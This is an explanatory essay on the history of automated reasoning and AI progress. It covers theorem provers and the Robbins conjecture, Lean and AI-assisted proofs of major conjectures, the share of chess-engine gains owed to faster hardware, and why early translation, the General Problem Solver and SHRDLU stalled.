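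Resolution was usually slow in practice, because any two clauses may combine and each new clause is added to the set. Suppose a search starts with ten clauses, tries each pair once, and gets a new clause from one pair in five. It has 19 clauses after the first round, then 44, 199, 3,950 and, after the fifth, about 1.56 million. Almost all of them are irrelevant to the proof. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon remarked that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to learn that it has failed to overcome this explosion, because a few runs make the failure obvious.

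Researchers found many ways to slow the growth. A program can discard a clause that follows from a simpler one, for instance, or use only combinations that trace back to the denied conclusion. With such restrictions, resolution provers solved many small problems but still could not find longer proofs.

### The Robbins conjecture

Their most famous success concerned Boolean algebra, the laws that govern "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to derive all of these laws. Two of them state that the order and grouping of terms in a sum don't matter. The third is

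$$n(n(x+y) + n(x+n(y))) = x.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are sets, $x + y$ can be read as everything in either set, and $n(x)$ as everything outside $x$. Then $n(x+y)$ is everything outside both sets, and $n(x+n(y))$ is the part of $y$ outside $x$. Together these make up everything outside $x$, so the outer $n$ gives back $x$. The equation is therefore true in Boolean algebra. Robbins wanted to know whether, conversely, anything that obeys the three equations must be a Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, tried to answer the question, failed, and passed it on to his students.

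William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem in October 1996 with a program called EQP. It derived new equations by replacing equals with equals. If it knew that $n(n(x)) = x$, it could shorten $n(n(a+b))$ to $a+b$. More often, it had to find substitutions for the variables that would make one side of an equation match part of another. A sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways by changing the order and the brackets, but EQP treated them all as the same sum, which saved a great deal of duplicate work.

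Steve Winker, who had worked on the problem at Argonne, had already made it easier by proving that the answer is yes if the three equations guarantee two elements $c$ and $d$ with $n(c+d) = n(c)$. EQP therefore only had to show that such a pair exists, rather than derive the laws of Boolean algebra. McCune also chose the maximum length of the equations the program kept, and tried several settings before one worked. The successful search took about eight days on one workstation and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The proof was short enough to check by hand.

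EQP had settled a question that good mathematicians had failed to answer for about sixty years, and had come closer than any earlier program to the important new theorem Simon had once forecast. But this was mastery of a narrow kind of problem. The Robbins conjecture involves three short equations and a one-line goal, and needs no other mathematics. A theorem in an ordinary textbook may depend on hundreds of definitions and earlier results, each of which gives a resolution prover more to combine. Many proofs also depend on an idea that isn't in the statement of the problem, such as a new function or an intermediate result. Winker had supplied the intermediate result for EQP, and provers of this type had no good way to find one themselves.

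### Checking proofs instead of finding them

In 1960, Wang had proposed an easier job for computers: formalising proofs that mathematicians already had. He thought this could lead to mechanical checking of new results, much as programmers debug a program. Software for this purpose is now called a *proof assistant*. One of the most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013.

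A person writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Here is a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`h` stands for a proof of "p and q", `h.1` for its first half and `h.2` for its second. The last line combines the halves in reverse order. The kernel would have rejected the proof if they had stayed in their original order.

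Writing proofs in this much detail takes a long time. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent over eleven years formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The work became easier as people built libraries of reusable results. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of the Riemann zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library. Their additions include a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved.

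### Language models and proof assistants

A language model can propose the ideas that resolution provers lacked, and when it writes in Lean, the kernel catches its mistakes. The combination resembles the Logic Theorist, which also tried promising steps first, using heuristics that people wrote. A language model instead learns its heuristics from a huge number of examples.

The kernel can also help to train the model, because it can check proofs of problems that nobody has solved before. Google DeepMind used it this way for AlphaProof, which learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still train on the mistranslated problems. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and learned from the ones the kernel accepted.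 For a very hard problem, it generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

In July 2024, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. According to Lean's website, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025.

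By then, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language for people to grade. In July 2026, the news agency AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks.

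AI also began to solve open research problems, which, unlike contest problems, are not guaranteed to have a fairly short solution that someone already knows. According to Lean's website, by January 2026 people and AI programs working together had proved and formalised results on open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in May that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It also reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

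Between those announcements, in September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They were developing an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and both groups used Lean to check their work. In OpenAI's solution, the equations break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof that needs no such force.

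### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula.

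Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work to the right version of the full problem. The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials. This was difficult because Stepanov's argument counts repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude worked out much of the replacement, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof doesn't show that Claude could have succeeded without an expert, but he also relied on Claude for mathematics he had not mastered.

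Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody could read it all, but checking the proof did not require that. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and described them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Together, the checks ruled out every way a formal proof could be misleading.

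| Possible fault | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| The files prove some other theorem | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Rubinstein listed its assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms |
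| Hidden code in the files deceives the checker | The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code |
| Lean's kernel contains an error | Several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof too |

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein also confirmed the proof of a more general hypothesis, about a family of functions related to zeta. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the whole proof in about 76,000 lines. It passed six checkers in five hours.

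A proof that exists only on paper takes much longer to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages on the same problem without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it in late November, and Masullo said it had problems and was far from ready.

### What provers still leave to people

Wang also made the first attempt to have a computer choose its own theorems. In 1958, one of his programs built about 14,000 formulas in an hour, tested them, and kept about 1,000 theorems that it classified as nontrivial. Wang was disappointed because most of these were still trivial. A kernel can check whether a theorem is true, but it has no rule for deciding whether it is important. People chose the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Robbins conjecture as problems worth solving. Lean's website describes Tau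 Ceti, a project to extend Mathlib in which AI programs write and review the formal mathematics, but people set the direction through lists of goals.

People also have to understand the results. Rubinstein used three AI programs to write a guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't fully prove, although the Lean version had no gaps. Williams notes that mathematicians hope to find ideas in the proof that they can use elsewhere, but it was too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet.

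Lean can check only what someone has expressed in its language. For the Riemann hypothesis, Loeffler, Stoll and others had already supplied the definitions, but the details still needed care. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary value at 1, where it is undefined, and the formal statement has to exclude that point. Large parts of mathematics aren't in Mathlib yet. Before a program can prove a theorem in those areas in Lean, a person or another program has to write the definitions, and Lean's kernel can't check whether they match what mathematicians intend.

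## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

Arthur Samuel came to think that his checkers program owed more to the speed of its machine than to its learning procedure. Machines then kept getting faster for another half-century. Between 1957 and 2019, the number of positions chess programs examined per second grew by a factor of about 10⁸. If faster computers explain all the progress, the early methods were already good enough and researchers only had to wait. Chess is the best test of this because its records go back sixty years and many old programs still run.

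### From speed to depth to strength

A faster computer lets a chess program look further ahead, but each extra ply multiplies the work. Even with alpha-beta search and perfect move ordering, the factor is about $\sqrt b$, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position. Chess has about 37, so each extra ply takes about six times as much work. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites the same sixfold figure from David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who wrote several books on computer chess.

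Ken Thompson tested how much an extra ply of search helped his chess machine Belle by having it play against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. According to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points in 100 games played in 1982 at depths from three to eight plies, and 217 points in 300 games played the next year at depths from four to nine.

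If every sixfold increase in speed adds one ply, and every ply adds about 200 points, then ten times the speed should add

$$200 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 6} \approx 257 \text{ points.}$$

In *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, Prost (2012) uses this relationship to explain why ratings rose almost linearly while computer speed grew exponentially.

The Belle results are imprecise because each match had only twenty games. In one match, the five-ply version scored 14½ points against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a lead of 168 Elo points. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, the true lead could be anywhere from about 20 to 430. The matches were too short to show whether extra plies become less valuable as the search gets deeper, so Heinz repeated the experiment with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, and played at least 1,050 games per match.

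| Depths compared | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 plies | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from searching one ply deeper fell by almost half. The side that searched deeper lost about as rarely as before, but it drew many games that it would have won at shallower depths, probably because an opponent searching eleven plies makes few mistakes that a twelfth ply can expose.

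### Sixty years of ratings

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues looked for the same relationship in historical records. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo, a leading program in 2019. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs after that. They measured computing power in positions per second and fitted a straight line relating the ratings to the logarithm of computing power. For Go, they used programs from 1990 onward, measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second, and worked out ratings from each opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones.

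| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain with ten times the compute | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings explained by compute | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |

Go programs with equal computing power often differed by hundreds of rating points, partly because those with Monte Carlo tree search used that power much more effectively.

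The result for chess is close to the 257 points estimated from Belle and to the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers expected from a tenfold increase in speed. It also seems to explain nearly all the progress. The compute that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, so the line predicts a yearly gain of

$$242 \times \log_{10} 1.38 \approx 242 \times 0.14 \approx 34 \text{ points.}$$

The programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, which would leave less than four points for better methods.

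### Why the line overstates the effect of hardware

This inference is flawed because methods were improving during the same years. Suppose that every seven years computers become ten times faster, which adds 120 points to a program's rating, and better methods add another 120. A line fitted to ratings and computing speed would then show a gain of 240 points for every tenfold increase in speed. It would fit the data perfectly, although half the gain came from methods.

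Levy and Newborn had run into this problem much earlier. They found that from 1978 to 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed, which matched the Belle experiments. Grace points out that hardware could explain the whole gain only if chess software had made roughly no progress in eleven years, which is hard to believe. Most programs had also passed the level where Belle's gains per ply began to shrink, so faster hardware should have added less than 200 points per ply.

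If compute is measured in positions per second, some software improvements count as extra compute, because a faster move generator increases that number on the same machine.

Thompson and colleagues tried the standard remedy of comparing changes instead of levels. If compute drives strength, an unusually large jump in compute should come with an unusually large jump in rating. In Go, this method lowered the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute only from 246 to 209 rating points. In chess, the estimate fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in compute explained 3% of the variation in rating changes.

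Thompson and colleagues consider this test very strict, since programmers may need time to take advantage of a new machine. Their main argument that compute causes the improvement is that engineers have shown it in experiments and developers have kept paying for more compute. Both are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but neither shows how many of the 242 points came from it. They also acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the algorithm changes programmers needed to use the extra power.

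### Old programs on new machines

Changing the program and the machine separately gives a more direct answer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) was one response.

For the old program, hippke chose Rebel 6, from a series that had won the computer world championship in 1992. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a 2020 computer, a difference of 1,215 points. Running both on the same modern processor gave Rebel about 200 times its original computing power. It still drew only 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 274 points of the original gap, or 23%, and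 better methods accounted for the other 77%.

Over a shorter period, hardware accounted for a larger share of the progress. Between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, good home computers became about eight times faster at running the program. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. This is half of the 379 points that separate the two versions on a rating list with many programs. It is 30% of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other, but such tests tend to exaggerate differences.

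Grace describes another test, this one unplanned. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved the programs on its rating list to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and their ratings rose by an average of 120 points. The table compares these results with the predictions from Thompson and colleagues' line.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Predicted gain in Elo | Measured gain in Elo |
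|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, one ply deeper, 1982–83 | About 6 times | 188 | 217 to 246 |
| Programs on the Swedish list, 2008 | About 8 times | 219 | 120 |
| Stockfish 3 | 8 times | 219 | 189 |
| Rebel 6 | About 200 times | 557 | 274 |

None of these comparisons is exact. Belle played itself, which probably inflated its gains, and chess programs can't make full use of extra cores. But the line seems about right for the early 1980s and seems to overstate hardware's contribution later on, as one would expect if each extra ply adds less strength than the one before.

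Newer methods also increased the gain from faster hardware. Slowing Stockfish 8 to the speed of a 1997 home computer reduced its rating from about 3,400 to about 3,000. The faster machine therefore added about 400 points to Stockfish 8's rating, but only 274 to Rebel's, even though Rebel's comparison started from an older computer. Some of the progress required both the new program and the new machine, so it can't be assigned to just one of them. This is one reason to distrust any single percentage. Another is that an old program gains less and less from each further increase in speed, so the share due to methods is larger over longer periods. hippke puts the share due to compute at about 50% over ten years and 22% over twenty-five. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* estimates that hardware accounts for about half the progress in both chess and Go, but describes the chess estimates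 as very noisy.

Extra thinking time can't make up for a large enough gap between an old chess program and a newer one. In *The future of computer chess*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, syzygy (2025) describes a match on the same hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish. Fruit had a thousand times as long to think and still lost heavily.

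Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, three years before Deep Blue beat him. This suggests that the hardware for superhuman chess existed before the methods did. But the estimate includes only the compute a program uses during a game, not the compute used to develop it. Stockfish's developers improve it by playing new versions against old ones, and they rely on modern computers to play enough games, so a programmer in 1994 might not have been able to write such a program.

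### What a steady gain in Elo is worth

A steady rise in Elo may look unimpressive for an exponential increase in compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that it depends on the scale. The Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds. If a player's expected score is $E$, the odds are $E/(1-E)$, and a lead of $\Delta$ points makes them $10^{\Delta/400}$. If $k$ times the compute adds $242\log_{10}k$ points, it multiplies the odds by

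$$10^{\,242\log_{10}k/400} = k^{0.605}.$$

The odds therefore follow a power law. Here is what this rule gives for two programs that differ only in compute.

| Compute advantage | Lead in Elo | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four, but the expected score can never pass 100%, so its gains soon become tiny. More compute may still be worth buying to beat a rival program, but it isn't needed to beat people. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. The cost of chess programs' hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how chess programmers turned from special-purpose machines to better software.

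The odds may not grow forever either. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a strong enough opponent can keep drawing however much compute the other side has. Draws became more common in the Fritz experiment, as one would expect if programs were approaching that limit.

### Compute in the other problems

In Go, computing power mattered enormously, but only after programmers had a method that could use it. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Monte Carlo tree search was invented in 2006, and spending on hardware first jumped two years later, when MoGo's developers began running their program on supercomputers.

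The effect of faster hardware is easier to measure in checkers, because an endgame table has the same contents whatever machine computes it. In 2001 the Chinook team recomputed in one month the eight-piece tables that had originally taken seven years, a speedup of about 84 times. There are about 86 times as many positions with ten pieces as with eight, so the ten-piece tables would have taken some 600 years at the original pace. The team finished them in 2005. But solving checkers also depended on a search method that could skip nearly all positions.

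Symbolic integration owed much less to hardware. Its decisive step, Risch's decision procedure, came from mathematics. A faster computer would not have let Slagle's program prove that $e^{x^2}$ has no elementary integral. The Logic Theorist's method was incomplete, so more speed would not have let it prove every theorem either. In research mathematics, by contrast, 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or about a century of running time in total. Nobody has measured how much of their success came from compute and how much from better models.

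Reading machines needed labelled data as well as compute. People had to supply the correct readings of the digits that LeNet-5 learned from. A faster computer can train a larger network or go through the same digits more often, but it can't find out what a writer meant by an ambiguous stroke. It can add to the data only a little, by making distorted copies of the labelled digits. Go programs that learn by self-play can use more compute to produce more labelled data, because the rules determine who won each game.

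Data makes it harder to explain progress in current AI models too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates of software progress almost tenfold. It suggests that most of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It also cites evidence that a few new algorithms account for much of the measured gain and help more in larger training runs, much as faster computers helped Stockfish more than Rebel.

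## Which early successes stalled, and where do those problems stand now?

A program that translated Russian, a general problem solver and a program that conversed about toy blocks all seemed as impressive at first as Samuel's checkers player. Each stalled with most of its problem unsolved, and faster computers did not change that. Machines have since become good at translation, conversation and many kinds of problem solving, but with methods that draw little on those programs.

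### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. The system, which Hutchins reconstructs in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, had a dictionary of 250 entries (whole words, stems and endings) and six rules. Most of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

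Dictionary entries carried code numbers, and the rules specified which codes the program should look for on neighbouring entries. In *gyeneral mayor*, a code on the second word made the program check the first for a matching code. If it found one, it printed the words in reverse order, as "major general".

The program chose between meanings in the same way. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes". The program printed "appears" if the preceding word had the code 241 and "constitutes" if it had 242. The name Vladimir had 241 and the word for law had 242, so the program correctly printed that Vladimir appears for work late in the morning and that penal law constitutes an important section of legislation.

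But the codes worked for these sentences and few others. The program would have printed "appears" even in a sentence that meant Vladimir is an important factor in a decision. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, it took the code from "compounds", although the subject of the verb was "science". It did not classify words as nouns or verbs and never chose between more than two English versions of a word, and none of its sentences were questions or negatives. Hutchins thinks a larger dictionary would have let it translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the method could not have extended to general text.

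Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights. He forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years machines might be translating in important fields, and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The publicity helped him win CIA funding for a full-scale project. His new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

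### The box in the pen

Better grammar could fix the mistake about oxygen compounds, but not the kind described in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In its example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding words supply that fact.

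A program could use nearby words as clues, taking "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool. That works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but gives the wrong answer for "The inkstand was in the pen", which has the same words. To choose correctly, the program needs to know the sizes of the objects. Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested supplying such facts. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia and a way to draw conclusions from it as people do, and he considered the idea "utterly chimerical".

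His warning that the easy problems get solved first applies even within a single sentence. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations, and rules settle all but four words, each of which still has three possible meanings. Only 3⁴, or 81, translations remain. The program has eliminated over 99% of the possibilities, but the last four words may take many times more effort than the first sixteen, and some may be impossible for it to settle.

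ALPAC (1966), a committee advising the American government, similarly found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. One system mistranslated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

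ALPAC remarked that the sentences from 1954 were more readable than this later output and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins points out that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, because they had to translate text that nobody had chosen to suit them. Government funding had totaled about $20 million over ten years. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

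Progress resumed when researchers stopped writing translation rules by hand. Around 1990 a group at IBM wrote a program that estimated the likely translations of words from a large collection of French and English sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. In 2016 Google began replacing its similar statistical system with neural networks. Today's language models learn from so much text that they acquire much of the encyclopedic knowledge Bar-Hillel said translation requires, without anyone writing it out for them.

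*WMT24++* (Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with dedicated translation services on news, literature, social media and speech, translating from English into 55 languages and dialects. A language model scored highest in all 55, but the scores were automatic, which makes them less reliable than human judgments. Zhang, Zhao and Eger had people assess literary translations in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, and professional translators consistently did better than the models of 2024, which tended to translate too literally. Machine translation is now useful every day for ordinary text in widely used languages, which ALPAC could not foresee, but these results don't establish expert level for every language or kind of writing.

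### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the General Problem Solver (GPS) to separate a method of solving problems from knowledge about any particular problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of GPS. The method, *means–ends analysis*, compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

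The Tower of Hanoi puzzle suits this method well. Two discs lie on the first of three pegs, the smaller on top of the larger. The player has to move both to the third peg, one at a time, without putting the larger disc on the smaller.

1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The action that would correct this is to move it.
2. The small disc is in the way, so the new goal is to move that one. It can't go to the third peg, where it would block the large disc, so it goes to the second.
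3. The large disc can now move to the third peg.
4. The small disc is the only remaining difference, and it moves on top of the large one.

The method is general, but a person has to prepare each problem for it. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains that the program needs a description of the possible states, the actions that change them, a procedure for detecting differences, and a table showing which actions might reduce which differences. This takes a few lines for a puzzle with discs and pegs, but for most problems other than puzzles, finding a good description is much of the work. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) is devoted to this issue.

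More search hardly helps if a problem is poorly described. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, illustrates this with a puzzle by John McCarthy. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard. A program that treats each domino placement as an action has to try an enormous number of arrangements, and a faster computer only lets it handle a slightly larger board.

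Someone who thinks about the colours can answer immediately. Removing two opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. GPS could search within the description people gave it, but it couldn't generate the idea of counting colours.

Adding rules caused a different problem. Michie describes a tiny imaginary world in which a blind robot can pick things up, let go of them and move between two places. Researchers who described such worlds in formal logic found that they had to list everything an action leaves unchanged. When the robot lets go of an object, for example, all the other objects stay where they are, but a program can't infer this without a rule. With 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact, there could be up to 100,000 such rules. Michie reports that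 they made automatic reasoning intractable even for the blind robot.

According to a history of AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), the field turned in the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs for particular subjects. DENDRAL, which identified chemical compounds from measurements, is a good example of the benefits of specializing. For one compound with 14,715,813 possible structures, it used stored knowledge of chemistry and data from a mass spectrometer to reduce the candidates to 1,284,792. A further measurement, the number of methyl groups, left only one. DENDRAL could only identify compounds, but Michie writes that it outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of them.

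Language models have brought back the general problem solver in another form. They can be given a problem in ordinary words, so nobody has to prepare a table of differences, and by 2026 they were helping to settle famous open questions in mathematics. Puzzles like those GPS solved can test how far this ability depends on familiar wording. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems that involved planning how to rearrange small stacks of blocks. When the same problems were disguised by changing names, such as "pick up" to "attack", the score fell to 52.8%. A conventional planning program is unaffected by such a change because it uses only the problem's logical structure.

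The gap has narrowed since then. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, but by less than earlier studies had found.

### A conversation about blocks

The most impressive early conversation program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and described in a 1972 book. It controlled a simulated robot arm over a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A person typed instructions and questions in English, and the program moved the blocks, answered, and explained its moves. When Winograd told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program replied that it had interpreted "it" as the taller block.

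SHRDLU could often resolve an ambiguity by checking the table. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or that it should go on a block that is in the box. If no blue pyramid was on a block, the program rejected the first reading. Bar-Hillel's translator lacked this kind of knowledge. Winograd could supply it because the table held only a few objects and the program had a complete record of their positions.

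Michie quotes Winograd's own example of a problem beyond the table of blocks. In one sentence, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". In another, the councilmen refuse "because they advocated revolution". Readers use their knowledge of politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. Michie concludes that the necessary knowledge reaches "into almost every corner of social and political life". More rules about blocks would not have supplied that knowledge, and no program could look up the answer in a complete record of society.

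Michie took SHRDLU as proof that knowledge was the right way forward. He was right, but people couldn't write enough knowledge down by hand. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that the techniques of this period were of little use outside "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered the MIT laboratory growing explosively in 1974. A few years later, researchers there found that its methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

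In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test modeled on Winograd's sentences about the councilmen. It consists of sentence pairs in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. A program that guesses gets about half of them right. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several language models had passed 90% by 2019. These models had learned from large amounts of text and then from examples of similar problems, without any explicit model of councilmen or permits. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that such scores proved common sense, since a model can sometimes find the answer from how often words occur together.

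Programs have since become much better at open conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. Told to play a human character, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time, more often than the real people were. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what the user types, was chosen 23% of the time. GPT-4o, which was not given a character to play, was chosen 21% of the time, so the result depends heavily on acting style as well as ability.

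Five minutes of small talk is also easier than working something out together. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 language models the same tasks with the requirements either stated all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out lowered performance by an average of 39%. The models often attempted a full solution too early and then kept relying on it.

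### Housework

SHRDLU's arm existed only as data in a computer, so it never dropped anything. Michie thought robotics looked like the simplest problem in AI but was really the most complex. He wrote that people underestimate it because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects. He considered a trip to the tobacconist's harder to automate than Apollo's flight to the Moon. A few equations describe everything that matters to the spacecraft's computer, but on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked, the door may be locked, and other people will be walking about.

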